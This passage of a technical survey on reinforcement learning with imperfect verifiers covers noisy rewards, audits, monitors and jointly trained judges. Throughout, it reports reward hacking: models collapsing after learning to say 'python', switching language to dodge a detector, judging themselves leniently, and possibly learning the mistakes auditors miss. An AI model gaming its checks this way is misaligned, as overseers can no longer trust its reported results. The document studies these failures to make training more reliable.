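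Reversing every result in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If a share p of groups is reversed, the average update is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times the correct one. At 20% noise the average update is still in the right direction and 60% as strong, and at 50% it is zero. Reversing single attempts does more damage, because it changes which attempts in a group score highest. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.864 when they reversed attempts one by one and 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs. They did not corrupt the penalty for failing to put the answer in a code block, so some of what the model learned under heavy noise may have been formatting.

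The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) flipped the verifier's verdicts on individual attempts at random. The underlying theory uses a quantity called J, the share of correct attempts the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. The test suite described earlier, which accepted 98% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones, has a J of 0.93. If errors are random, the policy should learn whenever J is above zero, but more slowly as J falls. Gupta and Joshi report that with a J of 0.3 the model scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8 with a perfect verifier, and that accepting wrong attempts lowered the score more than rejecting correct ones.

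Random errors are the easy case because a policy can learn to exploit only consistent ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters against verifiers with deliberate faults.

| Fault in the verifier | What happened to true accuracy |
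|---|---|
| Rejects or accepts at random, up to 50% of the time | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levelled off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapsed to almost zero |

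Training withstood systematic false rejections because both models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector.

The two trigger words led to different results because of the habits that came with them. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but one that learns to mention "python" starts writing code it can't run and then invents the output. Gupta and Joshi report 0.6% accuracy in that case, against 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

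Egashira and colleagues measured this using conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage did no harm, because they became rarer. The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would go. When the team removed half of the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer, its error rate fell but training went worse, because the model learned to guess too high or too low.

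A real test suite can have systematic faults and still do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short problems. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out problems, scored with the larger test set, the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

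Zhang audited 2,821 cases in which the original tests had rewarded a program that failed the larger set of tests, and judged almost half of the programs to be wrong. But the share of wrong programs didn't grow over 400 steps, and the model made the same mistakes before training. The tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the model was making anyway, and the model doesn't seem to have learned to make them on purpose.

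A more capable policy might exploit verifier errors that a weaker one does not. Zhang's experiment covered only small models, short programs and brief training, and Zhang names the Qwen team's claim as one possibility it leaves open. The degraded verifiers described earlier that did no measurable damage were also tested with small models. Gupta and Joshi's survey found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and that few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Whether an error is harmless depends on the policy as much as on the verifier, so results from a weak policy don't show that the same error will be harmless with a stronger one.

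Occasional exact checks may keep a faulty verifier useful for longer. When Egashira and colleagues used the true scoring rule on one step in ten, training that had levelled off too low recovered almost fully. To prevent the collapse, they had to use the true rule on every second step. Neither verifier changed during these runs. The models mostly kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

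### How much ordinary work qualifies

A fixed reward function can keep working if it covers what people want from the task, the policy can't access the system that computes the reward, and new tasks or opponents keep producing a mix of high and low scores. A reward function with errors can also keep working if the policy can't learn to trigger them or gains nothing by doing so. Developers need to recheck whether the errors remain harmless in this way for each stronger model.

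In some software work, a fixed reward comes close to covering everything that matters. When programmers translate a library into another language, the new version should give the same outputs as the old one, and a program can compare them on any number of random inputs. The same rule suits compiler optimisations that must not change what programs do, and faster versions of existing functions, although it doesn't cover readability.

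Full proofs of correctness cover less software. Tan describes formal verification as protecting a narrow set of critical components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography, with proofs often three to ten times as long as the code. AI provers could make the proofs much easier to produce, but somebody would still have to write a specification of what the users want, and for most applications nobody has done so.

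Fixing a reported bug usually fails the first condition, because the report and its tests describe only part of the intent. Designing a web page and deciding which of forty complaints to deal with first usually fail it too. In office work, too, a program can check some results, such as whether a timetable has no clashes, a converted invoice keeps every figure, or a ledger agrees with the bank statement, but no fixed rule can determine whether a memo will help its reader. An agent could still pass the ledger check by inventing an entry for the difference.

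Probably only a small share of whole jobs meet these conditions, though any percentage would be a guess. A larger share of individual steps do. For example, developers can train an agent that prepares quarterly reports against exact checks on arithmetic and file format for as long as they like, but they need a different kind of verifier for its choice of what to include.

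## Updating the reward from outside the training loop

A verifier's verdicts can't show where it is wrong, so fixing it requires outside information. This can come from people who review the work, or from a separate system that has data the verifier lacks, such as the commands an agent ran to produce a patch.

In an early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the true reward. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward predictor learned to assign rewards that explained these choices, and the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward. As with Elo ratings in chess, a larger difference between two clips' predicted rewards meant a higher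 predicted chance that the person would prefer the higher-scoring clip.

While the agent trained, the system kept sending clips of its latest behaviour to the person, and the predictor kept learning from the person's answers. The team trained several predictors and asked about the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most, although this made results worse in some tasks. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

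The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start and then freezing the predictor. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The predictor had learned only part of the reward from the early clips. New comparisons of the agent's current behaviour kept it from exploiting such gaps.

Later work on language models kept the learned predictor but did not always collect fresh comparisons. DeepSeek-AI, for example, limited the risk of reward hacking by using its learned judges only near the end of training. For coding agents, fresh information now comes in several other forms.

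### Removing tasks with the wrong tests

Each coding task comes with its own tests, so developers can remove a faulty reward by dropping the task. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team built an agent to judge which tasks have faulty rewards. It receives the task description, the code repository, the tests and, in one version, the maintainers' patch. It reads files and runs commands, then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. The team runs the judge several times and takes the majority verdict.

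The team compared these verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that matched the labels, and recall is the share of positive labels that the judge found.

| Version of the judge | Clear instruction: precision, recall | Matching tests: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes | 95.5%, 92.2% | 73.5%, 76.6% |
| Five votes | 97.2%, 89.6% | 72.7%, 85.1% |
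| Three votes, with examples | 100%, 85.7% | 78.7%, 78.7% |
| Three votes, with examples and the maintainers' patch | 100%, 83.1% | 75.9%, 87.2% |

The names of the measures suggest that a positive verdict means approval. If so, about a quarter of the tasks that the last version approved for matching tests had tests that didn't match. The recall figures are consistent with 77 clear tasks and 47 tasks with matching tests, so changing a few labels could shift them noticeably.

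The team then trained a Qwen-Turbo model on the filtered tasks. It did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than a model trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team shows these results only as training curves, without stating the size of the gains. The last version of the judge took 27 turns on average and as many as 57. That is a lot for a single check, but developers run it only once per task, however many times the policy later attempts that task.

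The filter judges tasks, not attempts, so it can't catch an agent that copies the published fix.

### Reviewing what the policy does now

The Qwen team's monitor, which nearly eliminated flagged passes, relied on a list of suspicious patterns. After each stretch of training, the team sampled attempts by the current policy, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searched these for new shortcuts. Any shortcut that kept recurring went on the list for the next round of training, along with the evidence that would reveal it, the information it might leak and how to respond to it.

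It makes sense for the reviewer to check more of the patches that passed the tests, since every bad patch the tests accepted is among them. But the reviewer is then less likely to notice good patches that the tests wrongly rejected.

Waiting for a shortcut to recur before listing it helps keep accidents off the list, but it also delays the listing of real shortcuts. If 1% of passing attempts use a new shortcut and the reviewer reads 200 of them, the reviewer has an 87% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once but only a 32% chance of seeing it at least three times. Training can reinforce the shortcut in the meantime. In describing this cycle, the team doesn't report how many attempts the reviewer read, which would largely determine how long the delay lasts.

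### Correcting the update with audits

An audit is a reliable check of whether an accepted attempt is correct. Moya and colleagues worked out how to use audits to correct training while leaving the faulty verifier in place.

Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. If the verifier never rejects correct attempts, the gradient of correctness is g − h. Ordinary training updates the model along g. Audits provide an estimate of h, and the obvious correction is to subtract a multiple of that estimate from the update.

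This can also make correct attempts rarer when they depend on the same parameters as errors. Suppose the policy for the date library has two parameters, one setting how often it submits a complete patch and the other how strongly it prefers special cases to general rules. Let the gradient of correctness be (2, −1) and h be (2, 1), so g is (4, 0). Subtracting 4h from the update makes errors rarer, but it also makes the policy submit fewer complete patches, including correct ones.

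Moya and colleagues avoid this by first removing the part of h that points along g:

h⊥ = h − (g·h ÷ g·g) × g

Here h⊥ is (0, 1), so moving along it changes only the preference for special cases. Projected audit correction moves the model along g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The table shows the immediate effect of each update, in arbitrary units.

| Update | Correct attempts | Accepted errors | All accepted attempts |
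|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: g | +8 | +8 | +16 |
| Simple correction: g − 4h | −4 | −12 | −16 |
| Projected correction: g − 10h⊥ | +18 | −2 | +16 |

Because h⊥ is at right angles to g, the projected correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged. Accepted errors fall when

λ × |h⊥|² > g·h

In the example, this requires λ to be greater than 8. Acceptance keeps rising while errors fall, so correct attempts must rise by more than acceptance does.

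The guarantee requires exact gradients and accurate audits that cover all the policy's errors, though partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors give a correction in roughly the right direction. It also applies only to a single moment. To limit the share of errors over a whole run, the correction has to stay strong as the policy changes. Even then, steady pressure towards errors can cause some to remain. If the verifier also rejects correct attempts, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

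In practice, the trainer can audit a random sample of accepted attempts. If the trainer audits a quarter of them, it counts each error found four times when estimating h. The estimate is right on average, but noisier than if every accepted attempt were audited.

The team tested the method on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which a small Qwen model learned to copy faulty hints. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

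| Training | Accepted attempts audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No correction | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simple correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Most of the benefit came from the audits, since the simple correction eventually did about as well as the projected one. Projection mainly made learning faster. After five rounds with full auditing, the projected version reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simple version.

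With a quarter of accepted attempts audited, the projected correction needed 72 audits per run, down from about 293 with full auditing. A program that was always right supplied these audits, but for real software, an engineer might have to study each patch. If half of the attempts passed in a run as large as DeepSeek-R1's, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones at five minutes each would take one person nearly thirty working years. A large run might manage with a smaller share, because the noise depends on how many audits inform each update, but the experiment doesn't show how small that share could be.

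### Learning from users' replies

People who use a coding agent at work check some of its output anyway. The Qwen team collected conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. A Qwen model read each user's reply and labelled the assistant's preceding work as positive, negative or neutral. It had to quote the words that supported its label and label unclear cases neutral. It separately recorded whether the user's criticism was fair.

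The team labelled 535,737 rounds from 125,528 conversations, where a round is one user message and the assistant's full response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users tend to complain when something goes wrong and move on when it goes well. More than half of the negative labels concerned errors in carrying out the work, and about a fifth concerned misunderstandings.

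One conversation can contain both good and bad work, so the team trained on spans. A span is everything the assistant produced in response to one request. For each positive or negative span, the trainer calculates

r = log(probability under the current model) − log(probability under the starting model)

The method compares r with a running average, z. Training on a positive span increases σ(β(r − z)), and training on a negative span increases σ(−β(r − z)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β sets its steepness. This makes the model more likely to produce work that users approved and less likely to produce work they rejected. The effect weakens when r is far from z, because the curve flattens at both ends. On neutral spans, the model learns to imitate the text.

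On Aone-bench, the company's internal software benchmark, span training scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates all the work equally. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 59.8% and 54.2%. Neither comparison uses the model's score before any training, so the gains measure the value of using the labels in this way, not the value of collecting the conversations.

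Throwing away rejected work was less successful. The team tried ordinary fine-tuning with different weights on the negative spans. The average score over three versions of SWE-bench was 41.8% at full weight, 44.4% at a weight of 0.8, and 37.2% with the spans left out. Much of what an agent does in a rejected attempt is apparently still worth learning, such as finding the right file before editing it incorrectly.

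Giving this feedback takes the engineers little extra time, although the labelling model still has to read every round. But the labels depend on what a user notices before sending the next message. If the assistant's date code fails only in leap years, an engineer may accept it in October and ask for the next feature. Under the labelling instructions, that counts as implicit approval, so training would reinforce the faulty code. When the bug appears in February, the complaint will probably come in another conversation. A company could trace bug reports and reversed changes back to the original work and relabel it, but those labels would arrive months late. User feedback is therefore better suited to misunderstandings and visible failures than to faults that appear later.

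### When an expensive check is worth buying

Developers can't have an expert examine every attempt, so they have to choose which ones to submit. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues studied this choice in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), using one verifier that uses few resources and gives each answer a score W between 0 and 1, and a resource-intensive one that is always right. They first assume that the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

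Suppose the expensive check costs 1, a wrong acceptance costs A and a wrong rejection costs B. For an answer with score W, accepting without the check has an expected cost of A(1 − W), and rejecting without it has an expected cost of BW. The developer should choose the cheapest of the three options. With A = 20 and B = 5, that means accepting scores above 0.95, rejecting scores below 0.2 and running the check on everything in between. A cheap verifier saves the most money when its scores are also sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1.

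This rule is dangerous for a policy in training because a successful hack can earn a very high score from the weak verifier, and a developer who checks only uncertain cases would never examine it. Kiyani and colleagues' full method doesn't assume calibration. It also sends a random fraction of the confident verdicts to the stronger check and uses the results to adjust both thresholds. They prove that the method keeps both error rates near chosen targets, even if later attempts depend on earlier verdicts.

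The 95% guarantee can be loose. With 10,000 wrong answers and random checks on 1% of confident verdicts, it allows the rate of wrong acceptances to exceed its target by about 30 percentage points. With 10% checked, the margin is still about 10 points. These are worst-case limits, and in the team's experiments the error rates settled close to their targets.

In one experiment, a language model filled in small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. With the resource-intensive check on every digit, it solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 checks per puzzle. With the selective method, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87 checks. With the lightweight verifier alone, it solved 33.6%. The selective method saved fewer checks on the hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight verifier's scores were less sharp. The experiments used the verdicts to accept or reject answers, not to train a model.

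### When reviewers can't follow the work

All these methods need someone or something that can tell good work from bad. Moya and colleagues used perfect audits, and Kiyani and colleagues assume a perfect but resource-intensive check. As a policy improves, its mistakes may become too subtle for its reviewers to catch, as happened with the language-model judges that missed most of the errors made by strong generators. Outside correction would then have the same limit as the verifier it was meant to repair.

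Projected audit correction could fail if the auditors recognise some accepted errors and miss others. The correction makes the recognised errors rarer without slowing the growth of acceptance, so correct attempts and missed errors together must become more common. Nothing in the method ensures that the increase goes to correct attempts, so the policy could learn to make the mistakes that its auditors overlook.

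Tools can help a reviewer find out whether a program works without understanding every line of it. In *Multi-step SWE*, the verifier copies the agent's files into a separate environment, rebuilds the program from its source code and runs its own tests. The agent's code has no permission to read the expected answers or change the reward. In speed tasks, the verifier also generates new inputs each time it grades.

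Developers can find some loopholes before a policy does. The benchmark's developers attacked early versions of these verifiers themselves. In one attack, a program stored its answers to repeated inputs, which made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs for each timed run. After each successful attack, the developers added a check, then confirmed that it stopped the attack and still accepted the reference solution.

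Such checks caught many faults that the agents had missed. The verifier failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning problems, not much below the 65% failure rate for all steps. One agent wrote a page-layout program that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. The public tests included only two cases of this kind, while the hidden tests included 22. The graders could catch this without being better programmers than the agent because their tests were based on a published standard. But nobody trained a policy against these verifiers, so their resistance to long optimisation is unknown. They also need a trusted reference, such as a standard or an older program, which much ordinary software lacks.

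Dividing the work into smaller parts can also make it easier to judge. Christiano and colleagues asked people about clips lasting a second or two instead of whole games, and *Multi-step SWE* grades each of a project's 5 to 15 steps separately. The evidence that this improves judgment is mixed. The Qwen team's repository evaluator gave both an overall score and the share of checklist items that a program passed. The checklist share agreed better with the original project's tests under three versions of the evaluator's instructions, but the overall score agreed better under two later versions. Parts that work separately can also fail when combined, so most verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* retest earlier features after each step.

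Selective auditing helps in a more limited way. An engineer who reviews a quarter as many patches can spend four times as long on each, which might be enough to build the program and test it with unusual dates. This makes better use of the engineer's ability, but it won't reveal a fault that the engineer couldn't recognise even with unlimited time.

The objection is therefore weaker where reviewers can test the work against a trusted reference. It remains serious for qualities that no test captures, such as whether a new design will be easy to extend in two years. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers weaker than the policy could keep improving its reward over many rounds.

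## Training the verifier together with the generator

People can correct a verifier only as fast as they can review its mistakes. Joint training tries to automate the correction by updating a learned verifier on the policy's latest attempts, often at every training step. Most versions run roughly this loop, though the order varies:

1. The current policy makes several attempts at each task.
2. Some source labels attempts as right or wrong.
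3. The trainer updates the verifier so that its scores fit the labels better.
4. The verifier scores the attempts.
5. The trainer updates the policy on those scores, and the loop starts again.

The second step is difficult because labels can't correct a verifier unless they are more reliable than it is, at least on the attempts where it is wrong. But if reliable labels exist for every attempt, the trainer could use them as the reward and wouldn't need a learned verifier.

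### Labels from an answer key

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) took their labels from known answers to mathematics problems. A program called Math-Verify extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known answer. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 96% of the solutions it accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right solutions because it often failed to recognise answers in unusual formats. A learned reward model handles varied formats better, but a policy can learn to fool it. Cooper tries to combine the strengths of both.

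Its reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, the reference answer and the attempt. At each step the policy makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the reward model's scores set the group-relative advantages. The trainer then picks one attempt that Math-Verify accepts. A second language model rewrites this attempt so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new answer doesn't match the key. The update to the reward model lowers

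−log σ(R(right) − R(wrong))

where R is the reward model's raw score and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the right attempt scores 3 higher.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify, fixed | 57.5% | 42.2% |
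| Reward model, frozen | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model, updated (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These are plain averages of the benchmark scores. For the frozen reward model with Qwen, the paper gives an average of 38.91%, which isn't the average of the five scores it reports.

In the Qwen run, the frozen reward model's scores jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy collapsed. Cooper's stayed around 0.5. This is strong evidence that a frozen learned judge can fail badly and that updating the judge can prevent this. But Math-Verify was also fixed, and training against it came within about half a point of Cooper on both models. That gap could easily disappear in a repeat run.

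The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed near 89.7% throughout, so updating it didn't make it a better judge in general. The wrong examples were all rewrites of correct attempts, not the policy's own hacks, so the two attempts in each pair probably differed little except in the faulty steps and the answer. Training on these pairs may have forced the score to depend on the answer rather than on whatever wording the policy would otherwise have exploited.

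### One model that writes and compares programs

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to do both jobs on 24,000 programming problems. The model writes four programs for a problem, and the problem's tests label each one. The model then compares programs in pairs and gives each a score, which the trainer rescales to v, between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a program that passed the tests and y = 0 for one that failed, the reward for a comparison is

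½ × the sum of (1 − |v − y|) over the two programs, counting only those with |v − y| ≤ 0.2

The model gets a reward of 0.9 for scoring a right program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. The cut-off at 0.2 means it gets nothing for scoring both 0.5. Without the cut-off, it could get a reward of 0.5 by giving every program that score without judging any of them, a failure called safe bet collapse.

If the comparisons include pairs of wrong programs, the model can also write empty programs that fail every test, then earn nearly full marks for recognising that they are wrong. Its total reward may rise while its programming gets worse. Singh and colleagues therefore train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. As a result, the model gets no practice at judging its attempts when all of them fail, which happens most on the hardest problems.

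The loop arises because the same model receives both rewards. A separate generator rewarded only for passing tests would get no extra reward for making its work easy to judge.

V1 rewards programs based on test results, never on the model's own comparisons. The experiment can therefore show whether learning to judge makes a model better at writing programs or at choosing among them, but not whether an updated verifier remains useful as a reward for longer than a fixed one.

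### The player and the referee

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest argument for updating the judge. If the reward model stays frozen while the generator improves, an "ever-stronger player" faces a fixed referee, and the team expects this "competence mismatch" to limit how good the generator can become. If one model does both jobs, what it learns as a generator should also make it a better judge.

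This argument is convincing when judging work takes some of the skill needed to produce it, as in noticing that a proof skips a case. It doesn't apply to a program that checks whether a list is in order. It also depends on a model's judgment improving along with its output, which someone worried about reward hacking would doubt.

URPO mixes three kinds of training data. On problems with known answers, a fixed rule sets the reward. On sets of responses that already have a ranking, the model scores the responses, and its reward is the Kendall's tau between its ranking and the given one. On open-ended requests, the model writes eight responses and scores them itself, and those scores become the reward. The open-ended requests are added only after the first 100 steps, so that the model has some practice at scoring before its own scores are used as rewards.

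The given rankings were essential. Trained without them, the model scored 62.4 on RewardBench, a test of judges, not far above the untrained model's 57.2. Versions trained with the rankings scored about 85.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-judging can fail without such support. The model checks its own answer against a list of requirements, and its reward is the share it marks as satisfied. A policy with an outside judge can raise its reward only by writing something the judge scores more highly, but a model that judges itself can also do so by becoming more lenient. In the unprotected run, the measured reward rose while the model's success at following instructions, as checked by fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

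Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, and it ends in saturation. To prevent it, they also train the model's judgment on labelled examples, replay older ones, and penalise the model for becoming more approving overall.

### Labels from agreement

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to train without an answer key. They started from majority voting, in which the model attempts a problem many times and its most common answer counts as correct.

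Voting can give mostly correct rewards for a while even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a problem whose answer is 15. Ten attempts give 12, four give 15, and the other 18 give scattered wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the ten and wrongly penalises the four, but it rightly penalises the 18. Training then pushes the model towards 12. Once 30 attempts give 12 and two give 15, every reward is wrong.

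The team calls this the consensus trap. When it trained a small Qwen model by voting alone, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of problems with a correct majority stayed around 70%. This is roughly what we would expect if voting only strengthens whichever answer is already most common.

CoVerRL adds a check after the majority vote. The model that generated the solutions judges whether those with the majority answer are sound, and the trainer keeps the problem only if most verdicts are favourable. To train this judgment, the trainer uses equal numbers of solutions with the majority answer, which it labels right, and solutions with the rarest answer, which it labels wrong. When the model rejects a solution, it also tries to correct it.

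During training, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of right ones. If the majority answer were right on 70 of 100 problems, a filter with those final rates would keep an average of 66.5 right answers and 15 wrong ones, raising the share of correct labels from 70% to 82%. In the experiment, the share reached nearly 88%, perhaps because the model's answers also improved. But the verifier caught only about 40% of wrong solutions when more than a fifth of the attempts shared an answer, so it was weaker against the shared errors that matter most here.

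The team also combined voting with an existing method for training models to check and revise their own work. The verifier learned to reject almost every solution, including the right ones, and the model's final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. The team attributes this to the training examples, in which right solutions resembled one another and wrong ones varied widely, so the model learned mostly to reject. CoVerRL's equal numbers of right and wrong examples may have prevented this, although it also used a different training algorithm.

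### Showing the judge a solution

An answer key can show that an attempt is wrong, but not where the mistake is. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, noticed that a model that can't find the flaw in an attempt on its own can often find it when given a reference solution, because comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem.

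One model serves as both teacher and student. Both roles see the problem and the attempt, but only the teacher sees the reference solution. The student writes a critique, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also earns a reward for each correct verdict. After training, it works without reference solutions.

The verifier then guides revision for up to 20 rounds, criticising each draft before the generator tries again. On problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at least once but in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, 27.4% of final solutions were right with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one of the same size. With a trained verifier of only 1.7 billion parameters, 21.7% were right. A verifier much smaller than the generator can therefore still be useful, at least when its training included reference solutions.

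Next, Wu and Raghunathan froze this verifier and trained the generator to use its feedback. The reward still came from known final answers, not from the verifier. They suggest repeating the cycle with a new verifier trained on the better generator's attempts, but report only one round.

Proofs don't have a final answer to compare with a reference, so DeepSeekMath-V2 (DeepSeek, 2025) trains a verifier to find flaws in written proofs and uses it to reward the proof writer. The verifier could give a bad proof the correct low score but invent the flaws it reports, so a second verifier, the meta-verifier, checks whether those flaws are real. As proofs get harder to judge, the system spends more computation on checking them and uses the results to label new proofs for training the verifier.

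Here extra computation partly replaces outside labels. Confirming that step seven of a long proof divides by zero is easier than finding that error in the first place, so searching many times and checking each reported error repeatedly can catch what a single reading misses. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that no reading notices, though. Wu and Raghunathan describe the meta-verifier as trained on human feedback, so the system still depends on people's judgments. In their experiments, using GPT-5.2 as a stand-in for the meta-verifier had little effect, but that was a different model on problems with final answers.

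### Whether updating caused the gains

Four of these systems have a comparison in which the verifier, or its training data, stayed fixed.

| System | What stayed fixed | Result when fixed | Result when updated | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, Hong and colleagues | Reward model | 29.2% | 58.0% | Extra training data and computation for the reward model |
| V1, Singh and colleagues | Programs used for practice at judging | Lower on all three benchmarks | Higher on all three | Probably little |
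| CoVerRL, Pan and colleagues | Verifier | 33.4% | 36.9% | Practice at judging |
| URPO, Lu and colleagues | Separate judge | 32.7% | 35.7% | Ranked responses in the policy's training data |

The figures for Cooper and URPO are averages over mathematics benchmarks for one Qwen model each. CoVerRL's averages cover first attempts on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

V1 has the cleanest comparison, between two versions that trained the model to judge programs. One used programs the starting model had written before training, and the other used programs from the current training step. The second version gave better results when the model later had to choose among its own solutions. To control for computation, V1 gave its baseline eight attempts per problem at writing programs, and gave its own method four at writing and four at judging. The method still solved more problems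 on the first try, by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two benchmarks and 8.7 on a third. In every version, however, the tests set the programs' reward.

Cooper let the verifier set the reward, but updating the verifier took extra data and computation. A fairer control would train it on the same number of new pairs, made only from the starting policy's attempts. If that version also avoided the collapse, the extra training would explain the result, and the verifier wouldn't need to train on attempts from the updated policy.

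In CoVerRL, freezing the verifier removed almost all of the advantage over plain voting, which averaged 33.1%. But the same model is both generator and verifier, so freezing the verifier also meant the generator got no practice at checking solutions. When the team kept that practice but stopped using the verdicts to filter labels, the average was 34.6%, so some of the gain seems to come from the practice.

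URPO's mathematics result has a similar problem. A version that never saw an open-ended request, and so never earned a reward from its own judgments, averaged 35.0%, which is most of the gain from the baseline's 32.7% to URPO's 35.7%. That gain probably comes from the ranked responses, which the baseline policy never trained on. On Qwen3-8B, URPO averaged 39.6% in mathematics, slightly below the 39.8% with a frozen judge.

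URPO did better on instruction following, where it outscored training with the frozen judge on all three base models, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. However, this evidence against fixed judges relies on grades from GPT-4o, which is itself fixed. The paper also reports that URPO's internal judge beat the separate one on RewardBench, 85.15 to 83.55. That score comes from a version trained without open-ended requests, which scored only 31.4 on instruction following, compared with 44.8 for the full mixture.

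Wu and Raghunathan controlled for computation but kept the verifier frozen. They began with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. More of the same training produced no gain, but the same number of extra steps with the verifier's feedback raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the next hardest.

Most of this improvement didn't require a better verifier. Across both sets, first-attempt accuracy was 23.7% before the extra training, 29.8% after training with the generator's own untrained feedback, and 31.2% after training with the trained verifier's feedback. The better verifier mattered more after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 39.4% with the untrained feedback and 43.3% with the trained verifier's. The answer key supplied the reward throughout, so the generator could still learn from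 the same reward after its plateau, once it had a different way of reaching good attempts.

None of these experiments compares rewarding the generator with an updated verifier to rewarding it with a frozen one, using equal data and computation. That comparison is the one most needed to support co-evolution.

### When one side gets too far ahead

Other fields began training opposing models together earlier. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images from random numbers and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. The discriminator trains on real and generated images, and the generator trains to raise that estimate for its own images.

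The images can be labeled automatically because the system tracks which ones it generated. But the labels record only an image's source, not its quality. A discriminator that learned to tell the date library maintainers' patches from the policy's would reject a correct patch in an unfamiliar style. Image generator training also ideally ends when the discriminator can only guess, so that D is 0.5 for every image, whereas a coding verifier must still be able to tell correct patches from incorrect ones.

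These networks can fail when the discriminator becomes too good. In one version of the method, the generator minimises log(1 − D), where D = σ(a) and a is the discriminator's raw score. The slope of this expression with respect to a is −D. Its size is 0.5 when D is 0.5, but only 0.001 when the discriminator is almost certain that an image is fake and D is 0.001. The generator's training signal is therefore 500 times weaker when its images are least convincing.

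Maximising log D instead gives a slope of 1 − D, or 0.999 in the second case, and this became a standard remedy. It works because the discriminator is a neural network, so the trainer can use it to calculate how each pixel should change. But a coding policy gets only a score. If eight patches all fail a new time-zone test, they all score zero, and those scores give no direction for improvement, however accurate the test is.

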